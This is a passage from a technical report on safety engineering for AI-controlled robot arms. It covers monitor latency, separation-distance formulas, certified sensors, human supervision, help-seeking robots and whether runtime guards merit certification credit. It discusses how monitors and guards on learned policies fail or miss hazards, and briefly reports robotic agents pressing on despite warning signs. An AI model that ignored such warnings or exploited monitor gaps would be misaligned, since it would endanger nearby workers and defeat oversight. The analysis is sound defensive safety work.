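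*Vision-Language-Action Safety* notes that a correct safety decision can come too late to be useful. Large models are slow. One vision-language monitor for a humanoid robot needed up to 1.4 seconds per answer, which adds up to 2.24 metres to the separation distance. Sentinel's GPT-4o judge took 14 seconds on average, enough time for a person to walk 22 metres. Lighter networks that only locate people or their joints take tens of milliseconds per image, which is close enough to a certified sensor's response time that the difference adds only centimetres.

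If a monitor takes a new image only after it finishes processing the last one, the worst-case delay is twice the time per answer. A person may enter just after the monitor captures an image. With one second per answer, the monitor then spends one second on an image of an empty floor and another on the image that contains the person, who can walk 3.2 metres in those 2 seconds. For the 0.1-second monitor, the delay is 0.2 seconds and the distance is 0.32 metres. Requiring two matching answers before a stop, to avoid false alarms, adds another full cycle.

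### Speed and separation monitoring

So far the calculation has assumed a fixed hazard. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot measures its distance from a person continuously and slows or stops when that distance gets too short, so its own movement enters the formula. The version in ISO/TS 15066 amounts to

$$S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + d_s + C + Z$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed, $v_r$ the robot's speed towards them, $T_r$ the time until braking begins, $T_s$ the braking time and $d_s$ the braking distance. $Z$ covers the errors in both measured positions. The person keeps walking throughout, while the robot continues at full speed and then brakes.

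The table shows the result for a robot that brakes at 3.3 m/s², with 0.30 metres for $C$ and $Z$ together.

| Robot speed towards the person | Distance with 0.1 s reaction | Distance with 1 s reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 1.19 m | 3.53 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.61 m | 2.28 m |

When the robot is moving, each second of delay adds more than 1.6 metres to the required separation distance, because the robot and the person are both closing the gap. At 1.0 m/s, it adds 2.6 metres. The robot with the slow monitor also needs more distance at low speed than the other robot needs at four times that speed. The method is useful because a robot that slows down can keep moving until a person is within 0.61 metres, but most of that benefit disappears when the measurement is late.

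No value of $Z$ makes up for a person whom the system has missed altogether.

Mobile robots are an added difficulty because people may approach them from any side. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 includes a dynamic separation distance for such machines.

### Fast and slow checks on a small arm

A trial in 2026 suggests how to divide the work between fast and slow monitors. Researchers pointed a fixed depth camera at a Niryo NED3 Pro, a low-cost six-joint arm, and ran two checks while the arm carried objects across a table. The geometric check detected any new shape in the image, calculated its position on the table and blocked commands that would take the tool too close. The semantic check asked a small vision-language model how many human hands were visible in the image. If the answer was zero, the arm treated the shape as an object and went around it, and otherwise it froze.

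The model took under half a second to respond on a local computer, while larger models on remote servers took seconds. It ran in the background, so a slow response never delayed the arm. But half a second is too long when a person's hand moves at 2 m/s, because the hand covers a metre in that time, which is farther than the arm carried any object.

The researchers therefore left moving intrusions to the geometric check. In one run, a skin-colour detector working at 30 images a second located a hand lying across the arm's path, and the tool went around it without entering a 7-centimetre zone. The hand was already there when the arm set off, so this single run didn't test a sudden reach. The semantic check worked for conditions that lasted. In another run, an operator alternately put a box and a hand in the way, and the arm went around the box but stood still for as long as the hand remained.

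Between two answers from the model, the scene can change. The researchers compared three ways of handling this on the real arm:

- If the arm treated every shape as a person, it never moved while a box was in the way and never delivered its load when the box stayed.
- If it relied on the latest answer, it delivered in all six runs, but in one of them the tool ended up inside the detected outline of the box. The camera had lost track of the box for four control steps, and a margin of 3 centimetres left no room for that.
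- If the margin widened as an "object" answer got older, the tool stayed outside the outline in all three runs and delivered in two.

Three runs against six can't show which of the last two is safer, but the underlying idea is sound because it treats the age of an answer the way the separation formula treats a delay.

The trial also shows why such a system can't replace a scanner. The detector treated any shape that touched the top edge of the image as the robot and discarded it, so it could miss a person reaching in from that side. If the model's reply contained no number, the software counted zero hands. The geometric check applied only to the tool, and in simulation the forearm sometimes swung through the zone that the tool avoided. Most of the check's reaction time came from waiting for the arm to finish its current command, whereas a certified stop acts on the drives without that wait.

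### Certified sensors, arms and computers

Several companies are trying to bring richer sensing into the certified layer. The table summarises what outside bodies have assessed. It is based on exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) for the sensor maker Sonair, Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026) and NVIDIA's June announcement of Halos for Robotics (2026). The safety integrity level (SIL) is the grade used in IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety. SIL 2 corresponds roughly to PL d.

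| Product | Assessed part | Assessor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonair ADAR | Ultrasonic detection of people and objects in a zone | exida | PL d, Category 2, SIL 2 capable |
| Mantis MR-1 | Robot arm with built-in safety functions | SGS Fimko | ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1, PL d according to the company |
| NVIDIA IGX Thor and Halos software | Computer, operating software and sensor link | TÜV Rheinland | Inspection for certification readiness under way in June 2026 |
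| Agility Digit | Human detection on a humanoid robot | None named | Not yet certified in June 2026 |

Sonair's sensor emits ultrasound and locates objects in three dimensions from the echoes. Wiley Industry News' *Adar One 3D Ultrasonic Sensor Expands Safety Concepts in Robotics* (2026) gives its field of view as 180 by 180 degrees, so it can detect an outstretched hand that a laser scanner covering a single plane would miss. Its certified function is to detect people, body parts or hazardous objects above a certain size in a protective zone and put the machine into a safe state, which doesn't require distinguishing a hand from a bag because the sensor responds to both.

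exida puts the average frequency of dangerous failures at 1.5×10⁻⁷ per hour. This uses up 15% of the upper limit for PL d and leaves the rest for the safety controller and the drives. The certificate requires the designer to verify the whole chain by calculation, and it applies to hardware version 1.3.5 and software version 2.0.0.

Automation World's *Sonair Launches Safety-Certified Sensor for Robots and Industrial Automation* (2026) reports Sonair's claim that the sensor is the first of its kind. The claim can only refer to three-dimensional sensing, since Pepperl+Fuchs' *Ultrasonic Sensor System USi®-safety in Accordance with Category 3 PL d* describes an ultrasonic safety sensor with the same performance level and a more fault-tolerant category. In All About Industries' *Certified 3D ultrasound sensor for safe person detection*, Sonair's chief executive makes a better argument, stressing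 that the sensor works independently of cameras, AI systems and motion controllers. Glare that misleads the policy's camera, for example, does not affect the sensor's ultrasonic echoes.

Mantis Robotics calls the MR-1 the first fenceless high-speed industrial arm with this certification, and credits "Physical AI". But its announcement describes the detection as range-based, which suggests that the certified function measures distances and needs no learned recognition of people. The arm reaches 0.9 metres and moves at up to 10 m/s. At full speed, a 50-millisecond delay alone lets it travel half a metre, so it still needs a separation distance without a fence. It can run fast only when the area around it is empty, and has to slow down when somebody enters. As with any arm, the integrator still has to validate the application.

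NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics is a platform on which other companies can build safety functions. Its IGX Thor computer contains a "safety island", a separate processor with its own power supply and clocks, which NVIDIA describes as SIL 3 capable. It helps against hardware failures, but not against wrong outputs, such as when a person detector misses a crouching worker.

Agility is using the computer and part of the software in its own human detection system for Digit, its humanoid. Both companies plan to prepare the system in NVIDIA's inspection laboratory before final certification by a third party. TÜV SÜD's earlier inspection covered the chip and the basic software under ISO 26262, a standard for road vehicles. NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* calls the operating software "safety-certified" but advises customers to check the scope of the current certificates, which is good advice for all four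 products.

Google DeepMind makes a more modest claim for its Gemini Robotics models, which can detect people who enter the robot's working area and are designed to stop when this happens. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* calls the feature ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", and leaves the user responsible for using the models and equipment safely. The behaviour resembles the scanner's, but an integrator has no response time or failure rate to enter in the separation formula.

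### When a guard allows a smaller fenced area

An uncertified guard can shrink the fenced area by making a tighter certified limit practical. Suppose an arm can reach 1.30 metres but its task needs only 0.80. The engineer sets a certified position limit at 0.85 metres, and the arm needs up to 0.25 metres to stop after reaching it. The arm then never gets further than 1.10 metres, so the fence can move in by 20 centimetres. An unguarded policy might trigger the limit so often that the engineer has to give it up, but a safety filter that holds the tool within 0.80 metres prevents most of these stops. If the filter fails, the certified limit still stops the arm, so the fence remains far enough away.

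A certified speed limit works similarly, because a slower arm stops sooner. If a person approaches at walking speed, each tenth of a second cut from the stopping time allows a light curtain or scanner field to be 16 centimetres closer to the arm. A guard can help the policy do its work within the reduced speed limit.

The guard may not be used to shrink the area if the shorter distance depends on the guard's own output. One of NVIDIA's example applications, an autonomous forklift that loads trailers, is such a case. External cameras create a virtual fence, and the robot drives at full speed while they detect no workers in the zone. TÜV Rheinland has inspected the concept. Because the robot's speed depends on this detection, the cameras, the person detector and the link to the robot would all need the evidence required for a safety function in an actual installation. Whether a learned detector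 can meet that requirement is partly a legal question.

An engineer can check any proposed layout by assuming that the guard always reports an empty area and recalculating the separation distance. The layout must still provide that distance. At the packing bin, the light curtain passes this check at 77 centimetres, and a guard that slows the arm whenever it recognises a sleeve doesn't allow the curtain to move closer.

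## Human oversight

The stops, fences and scanners described so far work without a human decision at the moment of danger. Companies that run robots also rely on people to supervise the policy, and a guard could take over part of that work. How much it could take over depends on what the person does, because "human oversight" covers several jobs.

### Four human roles

A manager approves the task before the robot arm at the packing bin starts. An operator answers the robot's questions, and somebody may watch the arm and stop it when it goes wrong. After an incident, an engineer works out what happened.

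| Role | What the person needs | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a task | Risk assessment, list of objects, conditions at the site | Hours or days |
| Answering questions | The robot's options in plain words, a view of the scene | As long as the robot can wait safely |
| Watching and intervening | A live view of the robot and the people near it, a working stop | Often less than a second |
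| Reviewing incidents | Time-stamped images, commands, alarms and stops | Days or weeks |

The approver often knows things that cameras can't show. Sinha and colleagues give the example of switching off a building's electricity, which is safe only during scheduled maintenance. Even if a robot recognises the switch perfectly, it still needs approval from someone who knows the schedule.

A person watching a robot relies on its movement to tell what it is about to do. Sinha and colleagues call a motion legible if an observer can infer its goal early, and they note that developers train most robot foundation models for task performance, not for how people perceive the movement. An arm that heads for a glove from the start gives the watcher more time to react than one that hovers between the glove and another object before dropping onto the glove.

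The reviewer is under no time pressure but depends on the records. Sinha and colleagues warn that a robot's stated reasoning can disagree with its actions, so a log of its explanations cannot replace a log of its commands. *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (2026), a proposal without peer review or empirical tests, specifies a separate monitor to produce such records. The paper derives that the monitor responds too slowly to take part in any reaction, so the reviewer is its only user. It also warns that if the monitor sets its reference values while the machine is still settling after start-up, a check can stop working unnoticed while the record looks normal.

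### How a robot decides to ask

A guard can hand a decision to a person by asking a question. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, built a system that chooses between acting, asking what the user meant, and asking a person to take the controls. It works in five steps:

1. The policy proposes ten different action sequences for the next phase of the task, such as grasping or placing.
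2. A world model, a network trained to predict future camera images, predicts the outcome of each.
3. A vision-language model describes each outcome in a sentence, for example "Robot inserts the block into the back right hole."
4. A second vision-language model, the verifier, treats these sentences as a multiple-choice question and gives each a probability of matching the instruction. "None of the above" is always among the options.
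5. The system keeps every option whose probability reaches a calibrated threshold.

If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks the user to choose. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to correct the movement by remote control and later trains on the correction.

In one illustration, the instruction is "put the block in the hole in the back left corner", and the verifier gives the matching action a score of 0.83 and every other option 0.07 or less. For "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", the left hole scores 0.42 and the right one 0.39. With a hypothetical threshold of 0.30, the robot acts on the first instruction and asks "left or right?" after the second. When the instruction is to use the front left hole, which none of the proposed actions reaches, "none of the above" scores 0.87.

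The threshold comes from conformal calibration, which here limits how often a correct option is excluded, whereas the failure detectors are calibrated on their false alarm rate. Yuan and colleagues collected 80 tasks, each a scene with an instruction, half of them ambiguous, and labelled the correct options at every step. For each task, they recorded the lowest probability that the verifier gave to any correct option. To keep all the correct options in at least 85% of new tasks, they set the threshold at the 12th-lowest of these values. The 85% rate holds provided that the new tasks resemble the calibration tasks and that the predicted outcomes and their descriptions are right.

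This bound does little to limit how often the robot asks questions. A system that always kept every option would satisfy it and ask about everything. Asking less often requires sensible probabilities, but vision-language models tend to be overconfident. Yuan and colleagues therefore have the model first list what the user might mean, with a probability for each meaning, and then judge the options separately under each. If the model assigns a 10% probability to the user being left-handed and all ten actions lead to the right-hand hole, "none of the above" gets a probability of about 0.10 instead of almost zero. Asking the model to reason step by step worked less well because it treated nearly everything as ambiguous, and in some versions it asked a question almost every time.

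### Measured success and human effort

The table gives the success rates for a real arm putting a cup into one of two bins or a block into one of two holes. Each rate comes from 20 runs.

| Method | Cup, clear instruction | Cup, ambiguous | Block, clear instruction | Block, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 35% | 35% | 30% | 30% |
| Uncalibrated verifier picks an action | 80% | 50% | 65% | 40% |
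| Calibrated verifier, asks questions | 85% | 65% | 70% | 55% |
| The same after learning from corrections | 90% | 80% | 75% | 70% |

When instructions are clear, most of the gain comes from choosing among ten actions, and the questions add little, but they help more when the instruction is ambiguous. On two of the tasks, the gain of 15 percentage points is only three runs out of 20, which could be luck, but success on the simulated task also rose, from 25% to 55%. Over all three tasks, the system with questions completed 35 of 60 ambiguous runs, compared with 23 for the uncalibrated verifier.

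Yuan and colleagues measured human effort as the share of a run's time steps in which a person intervened, averaged over runs. On the cup task, it was 0.06 for their system, 0.10 when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 0.16 when the robot asked for help because several copies of its policy disagreed. On the block task, the figures were 0.05, 0.06 and 0.26. A question counts as one time step however long the user takes to answer, which favours the system that asks questions. But the measure does not count time spent watching, which is most of the work for a person who supervises every run. The figures therefore show how often people intervened, not how much of their time the robot took.

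Kim and colleagues recommend reporting the intervention rate together with the success rate, the detector's settings and its calibration data, because changing the threshold changes both rates. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares the two rates. Its policy retrieves similar past examples and requests expert help when its uncertainty about their relevance is high. It reached its target success rate in 11 of 12 settings, and it succeeded more often with less help than a rule based on how far the current image was from earlier ones.

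This check also misses the glove, because if the model describes every proposed action as picking up a grey bag, only one option remains and the robot doesn't ask. Yuan and colleagues' system runs its check only two or three times per task, before each phase. This timing works for questions, since the robot can wait for an answer before it moves, but a hand that arrives after the grasp has begun doesn't trigger another check.

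### When a question is worth asking

Robots can also fail to ask for help despite warning signs. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Yeke and colleagues in which robotic agents kept following instructions despite unclear images and doubtful physical conditions. In such cases, the robot may estimate its uncertainty well but not use the estimate when choosing an action.

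The same survey discusses having the robot ask only when the expected benefit of asking outweighs the burden, which is a better rule than asking whenever the risk is high. Suppose the arm has a 10% chance of dropping a bottle, which would take five minutes to clean up. If an answer would cut that chance to 2%, it would save 24 seconds on average, so a ten-second question is worthwhile. If the answer would cut it only to 8%, it would save six seconds, and the robot should not ask. If the bottle is already slipping, the risk is very high, but asking is useless because the answer would come after the bottle had landed.

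The robot may also need different kinds of help from the person. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of such decisions, distinguishes "clarify" from "escalate". Escalation is for ongoing damage, irreversible states, and cases where the robot has no reliable remedy of its own. If a bottle of acid is leaking over the floor, for example, the robot should escalate rather than ask "left box or right box?"

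### ASIMOV-Agentic

On 30 July 2026, Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Agentic alongside its Gemini Robotics 2 models. The benchmark tests the planning model that gives a vision-language-action (VLA) model its tasks. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the planner has to refuse tasks that break operating limits, trigger a protective stop after a hardware fault or when a person is too close, withhold tasks that the VLA probably can't do, and ask for human help when an instruction or scene is unclear. The last two requirements involve resolving uncertainty, so the planner must recognise the limits of the VLA's abilities and of its own information.

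*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces the benchmark without giving scores and refers readers to a separate safety report. The launch figures cover a related but different ability, which is noticing people within a metre. According to a compilation in *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), the new planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, scored 93.0% on this test, up from 51.1% for its predecessor four months earlier, in April, but still made errors in 7% of cases.

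Even a high ASIMOV-Agentic score would not show whether the system responds in time. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) finds that the benchmark covers decisions about payload, reach and whether to stop or continue, but not faults that occur at a particular moment or disturbances while the robot is moving. It also finds no available benchmark for timely safety responses that measures the whole delay on a real robot. The delay can be long. Utomo reports that the planner's streaming interface accepts at most one image per second, and a person walks 1.6 metres in that time.

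### The alarm burden

Suppose that 1% of a robot's episodes are dangerous, and that a guard catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. (These figures are invented.) In 1,000 episodes, the guard would catch nine of the ten dangerous ones, miss one, and raise about 50 false alarms, so only about 15% of its alarms would be real.

With one arm and one episode a minute, an alarm comes about every 17 minutes, which is tolerable if the supervisor spends 30 seconds on each. But guards are often justified on the grounds that one person can supervise many robots. With ten arms, an alarm comes about every 100 seconds, and a quarter of the alarms arrive while the supervisor is still handling the previous one.

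Catching more of the dangerous episodes does little to make the alarms more credible. Even if the guard caught all ten, only 17% of its alarms would be real. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would make almost half of the alarms real. Improving the policy, however, gives the supervisor much less reason to take any particular alarm seriously. If only one episode in 1,000 is dangerous instead of ten, the same guard still raises 50 false alarms, and fewer than 2% of all its alarms are real.

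If the guard detects nine of ten dangerous episodes and the supervisor dismisses every third alarm without looking, together they catch six.

### Attention, reliance and takeover

The best-known experiments on how people supervise machines come from military watchkeeping, aviation and driving. The effects they found probably run in the same direction for people supervising robots, but their size may differ.

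Attention fades quickly when little happens. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Mackworth (1948) had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in equal steps and occasionally made a double step. They missed roughly one double step in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that. Watching a packing arm for rare mistakes is a similar task, though the scene is more interesting to look at.

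People also stop checking automation that is usually right. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people in two experiments with a simple flight simulation. An automatic system monitored for engine malfunctions, and participants had to catch the ones it missed. While also steering and managing fuel, they caught 33% of these malfunctions if the system's reliability stayed constant, but 82% if it changed every ten minutes. When they had no other tasks, they did well in both conditions. This is a problem for robot supervision, because companies install guards so that the supervisor can do other things. The supervisor must then catch the one dangerous episode in ten that the guard misses, having learned to assume the robot is safe whenever the guard raises no alarm.

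Taking back control also takes time. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 seconds if they had been reading, and the slowest took almost 26 seconds. An arm moving at the reduced speed of 0.25 m/s travels 1.15 metres in 4.6 seconds. A worker beside the bin should respond faster than the drivers did, because pressing a stop button is simpler than taking over a car and an obvious emergency speeds people up. A remote supervisor may not, because they first have to work out from a camera image which arm has a problem and why.

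The guard can avoid this by pausing the arm first and then calling the supervisor, who decides only whether it may continue. The decision no longer has to come within a second, provided the arm can wait safely in that position. But if 85% of the pauses are false alarms, the supervisor will soon get used to pressing "continue", which restarts the dangerous movement when an alarm is real. The display should therefore show what triggered the pause, and the engineer should record how long supervisors look before they press the button, because an average of one second would suggest that they aren't assessing the alarms.

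### What a guard can take over from people

Of the four roles, a guard helps most with watching. It applies the same checks to the thousandth episode as to the first, and it can let a supervisor look only at flagged moments instead of following every movement. Even an imperfect guard is an improvement if the supervisor did not detect problems reliably without it. A guard can also spare the reviewer from searching hours of recordings for the relevant seconds.

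People are still better than current policies at the manual part of an intervention. Utomo reports that ER 2 scored 74.0% when it directed a person operating the robot remotely and 60.0% when it directed a VLA. The comparison doesn't show why, but a person can fill gaps in an instruction and recover from a bad grasp.

Approving a task is different, because it includes deciding which risks are acceptable. Conformal calibration converts a target, such as the 85% used by Yuan and colleagues, into a threshold, but the target itself can't be calculated from the robot's data. Whether a wrong choice in 15% of tasks is tolerable depends on whether the robot is sorting cups or medicines, who bears the harm, and whether those people agreed to it. A language model can predict what most people would accept, but the workers at the bin can reasonably object to a decision made on that prediction alone,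 and a person has to be there to hear their objection.

A guard also can't authorise a new use. If a customer starts sending kitchen knives through the packing line, the policy may handle them well and every score may stay low, but nobody has assessed the cell for blades. *ARC* (2026), which proposes its own robot governance system, likewise argues that the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark tests how a model behaves under test conditions but doesn't establish what a particular robot is permitted to do at a particular site. The guard can refuse objects that aren't on the approved list, but a person has to write and update that list.

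A runtime guard cannot be held accountable for the outcome. After an injury, it can supply a log of its scores and commands, but only people and organisations can explain to the injured worker why the threshold was so high, pay for the harm and change how the company works.

### Why a person cannot replace a stop

Nor can a human supervisor replace the certified stop at the bin, mainly because people react too slowly. The stop must bring the arm to a standstill within 400 milliseconds of the beam being interrupted. Even a very quick supervisor may take a second to notice the hand, understand the danger and press the button. At 1 m/s, the arm travels a metre in that time, before it even starts braking.

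Even a supervisor who reacts quickly may be looking at another arm, or the worker's back may block the camera. The person who should press the emergency stop may also be the one whose hand is trapped, so a designer can't count on anyone pressing it in time. If a cell is safe only when the supervisor reacts within a second, it needs a light curtain, a slower arm or a fence.

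## Whether a guard can count towards certification

So far, the designer has had to place the light curtain and grade the stop as if the guard were absent. Companies that build guards would like them to count towards certification, so that the risk assessment could rely on them and some other part of the robot would need less assurance.

That other part might be the learned policy, because the guard limits what the policy can do, or it might be the stop or the light curtain, because the guard does some of the same work. Aviation has a precedent for relief for the policy, but that precedent doesn't support relief for the stop, which is much harder to justify.

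### AI inside and outside the safety function

ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), distinguishes AI inside a safety function from a conventional safety function that guards AI-controlled equipment. It also covers AI used to design safety functions. At the packing bin, the light curtain and its safety controller are a conventional safety function guarding an AI-controlled arm. If a trained network has to recognise the worker's hand before the arm stops, the AI is inside the safety function.

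An assessor can apply the existing standards to a conventional function without examining the policy. If the function contains AI, the network's mistakes become the function's mistakes. ISO/IEC explain that engineers can show compatibility with functional safety when they have a transparent and sufficiently complete model of the behaviour, for example one based on a known scientific relationship. Such a model exists for the braking distance of an arm, but not for how the pixels of a grey glove differ from those of a grey bag.

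Three designs show where guards fall:

| Guard | Position of the AI | Can it earn a performance level? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules on safety-rated hardware | Outside the safety function | Yes, by the usual procedure |
| The same rules on an ordinary computer | Outside the safety function | Not until the hardware and software pass assessment |
| Decision depends on a learned score | Inside the safety function | No established procedure yet |

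A guard with fixed rules might compare the arm's joint positions and speeds with limits stored in a safety controller. Once engineers have specified and validated it, this guard is a certified safety function. But the whole chain has to qualify, including the inputs. PACS, the path-consistent filter, uses fixed equations, yet the safety function still includes AI if a trained network supplies the position of the worker's hand.

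On an ordinary computer, the same program may produce the same outputs, but nobody has shown how often the computer fails. Suppose it freezes once in five years of continuous operation and the arm then keeps moving. That is about 2.3×10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, which is low enough for PL a but 23 times the upper limit for PL d. The policy may also run on the same computer and take processor time that the guard needs. Moving the guard to a safety controller solves both problems, and this is often possible if the guard is a small program with fixed rules.

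Moving a learned score to better hardware removes only the breakdowns. FIPER would miss the same failures on a certified processor.

TR 5469 discusses such components. It sorts AI technologies by how well existing standards fit them, and their uses by their effect on the system. For technologies that the standards do not fit directly, it describes a three-stage procedure with acceptance criteria. Its protective measures include a "supervision function with constraints", which is close to what a guard does. But a technical report sets no requirements, so a manufacturer cannot have a guard certified against it.

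ISO and IEC are preparing a technical specification, TS 22440, that does contain requirements. A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, an entry for a project that began in February 2025, says Part 1 sets requirements for the same uses of AI and is intended for use with the applicable functional safety standards. It would therefore supplement ISO 13849-1, not replace it. Part 2 gives guidance, with details on machine learning. Part 3 contains examples, and voting and comments on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. A committee draft can still change, so manufacturers can use the series to prepare but not yet to prove compliance.

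### The aviation precedent

The standards organisation ASTM International published practice F3269 for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and revised it in 2021 to cover aircraft systems more generally. It addresses functions too complex for the usual software assurance, such as a learned flight planner. Engineers surround the complex function with a monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions, much as in the Simplex architecture.

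Supporters of certification credit for guards argue that assurance should go where it prevents accidents. If the monitor always detects danger in time and the recovery function always works, a planner error can disrupt the flight but can't cause a crash. The monitor, the switch and the recovery function then need the high assurance level, but the planner doesn't. Requiring it of the planner too would add cost without improving safety, and might keep a useful planner from being used. The aviation authority still has to accept the argument for each aircraft.

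The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) shows that a late takeover can work. The US Air Force has used it on F-16 fighters since 2014 and credits it with saving several pilots, including some who had lost consciousness. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at about 5 g. It compares that path with a stored terrain map and takes control only when further delay would leave too little room to recover. In a 30-degree dive at 200 m/s, the aircraft loses roughly 140 metres of height during the pull-up alone.

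These rescues are better evidence that the method works than that it should earn certification credit. Auto GCAS protects trained pilots, so its record doesn't show how well it would protect an aircraft flown by something less reliable. A list of rescues also doesn't give a failure rate, because it leaves out the cases where the system should have acted but didn't.

Its engineers also had advantages that the designer of a packing cell lacks. They knew from tests how the aircraft responds to its controls, whereas the arm may pick up an object of unknown weight or push against something soft. They could use a map to locate the ground, but a camera has to find a moving hand. Test pilots could try the recovery beforehand because pulling up is right in almost every case, while the right recovery at the bin depends on whether the gripper is holding a hand or a bag of glass jars.

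Some of the robot's work meets these conditions. When an arm moves through free space towards a fixed boundary, engineers know its dynamics and can test braking as a recovery. Robot safety standards already grant this kind of credit. They don't require PL d from the software that plans the arm's path, because the protective stop has PL d. The argument fails when the guard has to identify what the gripper is about to close on.

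### The case for an extra layer without credit

Opponents of counting a guard towards certification accept that it can make a robot safer, but they don't want it to lower any other requirement. A designer who gives the stop a lower performance level because a guard exists is relying on an unassessed function in place of an assessed one. The guard may also fail in the same situations as the policy, and its developers may change it after the assessment.

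A protective layer can be compulsory without earning credit towards certification. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires most machines to have an emergency stop, but only as a backup to other safeguards and "not a substitute for them". A guard could have the same status. Similarly, Or proposes a detailed scheme for authorising a policy's actions but does not offer it as a replacement for standards, controller design or certification.

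*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a different argument, which both camps can use. Its "action safety" and "decision safety" correspond roughly to physical and semantic safety. It adds human-centred safety, which depends on whether people find the robot predictable and can trust it over time.

They argue that no single mechanism covers all three. Training a model to behave safely improves its usual behaviour, but if it fails in an unfamiliar situation, no separate check stops its output from reaching the motors. A physical safety filter can prevent a collision but can't detect that handing over a knife is dangerous in a particular context. A language model that checks plans may flag that danger, but it can hallucinate and can't guarantee safe movement. Methods that infer what people want give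 no hard guarantee either, because people's wishes are ambiguous and change.

Kim and colleagues propose separate modules that monitor perception, planning and control. A decision gate can reject a plan and request another, and an action gate makes the final physical check on each command. The modules should work together and allow independent verification and updates, and the policy should not be able to bypass them.

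This position paper argues that separate guards are necessary, which does not establish that they are sufficient or deserve credit. Still, it proposes independent verification and a gate that the policy can't bypass, both of which supporters of credit need. Two other proposals weaken the case for credit. Frequent updates make old test results less relevant. The paper also suggests aligning the internal representations of different layers to make the guard faster and less cautious, but if the guard then relies on the policy's features, both may mistake the glove for a bag.

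Supporters and opponents of giving guards credit towards certification can agree that a verified stop function reduces the safety assurance required of the learned policy. They disagree about guards whose decisions nobody has verified, and about whether several moderately reliable layers can together replace one highly reliable function.

### Three million hours

A company might try to settle the matter by running many robots and counting dangerous failures. If failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$, the probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To support a rate below $\lambda$ with 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 5%:

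$$e^{-\lambda T} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T \ge \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

Showing that a guard meets the upper limit of PL d, 10⁻⁶ per hour, takes about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. Running continuously, one robot would need 342 years and a hundred robots almost three and a half years. A single failure raises the total to about 4.7 million hours. Even a respectable trial of 10,000 hours without a failure supports only a rate below 3×10⁻⁴ per hour, which is three times the upper limit of PL a.

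The hours also have to be representative. A night shift in an empty hall provides no evidence that a guard can detect hands. A thousand robots with the same model and the same lighting don't provide a thousand independent tests, because they may all share one blind spot that the lighting never exposes. Somebody also has to notice the failures. If the guard misses a hand and the arm happens to turn away, the log looks the same as it would for a safe hour.

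Changing the model may restart the count of operating hours. If developers retrain the guard every four weeks, they need about 4,500 robots running around the clock to collect 3 million hours before the next version. ISO/IEC describe how continuous improvement moves a function away from the behaviour that engineers tested. Some evidence can carry over, because developers can replay old camera recordings through a new hand detector and compare its outputs with the old detector's. Replay works less well for a new policy, because different actions would have led to different images.

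Retraining only the policy is less of a problem for a conventional stop. A light curtain reacts to an interrupted beam whatever the policy is doing, so the safety evidence for it remains valid as long as the arm stays within its specified speeds and loads.

### Adding up moderately reliable layers

Supporters of credit have an answer to the 3 million hours. Suppose the policy attempts a dangerous movement no more than once in 1,000 hours, and the guard misses no more than one such movement in 1,000. Together they would cause at most one unprevented dangerous movement in a million hours. The policy's share takes about 3,000 hours to demonstrate and the guard's share about 3,000 challenges without a miss. (The confidence that both claims hold is then about 90%, not 95%.)

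Multiplying the policy's rate of dangerous movements by the guard's miss rate is valid only if the guard performs as well on the policy's actual mistakes as it does in tests. If the dangerous movements come from mistaking gloves for bags, and the guard misses half of them, the combined rate is 5×10⁻⁴ per hour, 500 times the calculated rate. Testing the guard only on the policy's real mistakes would avoid this error, but at one dangerous movement per 1,000 hours, collecting 3,000 of them would again take 3 million hours.

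Engineers can save that time only by constructing the challenges themselves, for instance by placing gloves among bags in a hundred arrangements. This is worth doing, but the result depends on how well they guessed what would go wrong. Supporters and opponents of credit differ most over how much to trust that guess. Engineers can examine every possible cause of failure for a brake or a position limit, but a grasp from a mixed bin has too many, so the opponents have the better argument there.

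### What design analysis can contribute

Certified components do not reach their safety levels through millions of test hours either. For hardware, assessors can instead calculate the rate of dangerous failures from the failure rates of the parts and the share of faults the device detects in itself. Testing alone would take 20 million failure-free hours to support exida's figure for the Sonair ultrasonic sensor, 1.5×10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour.

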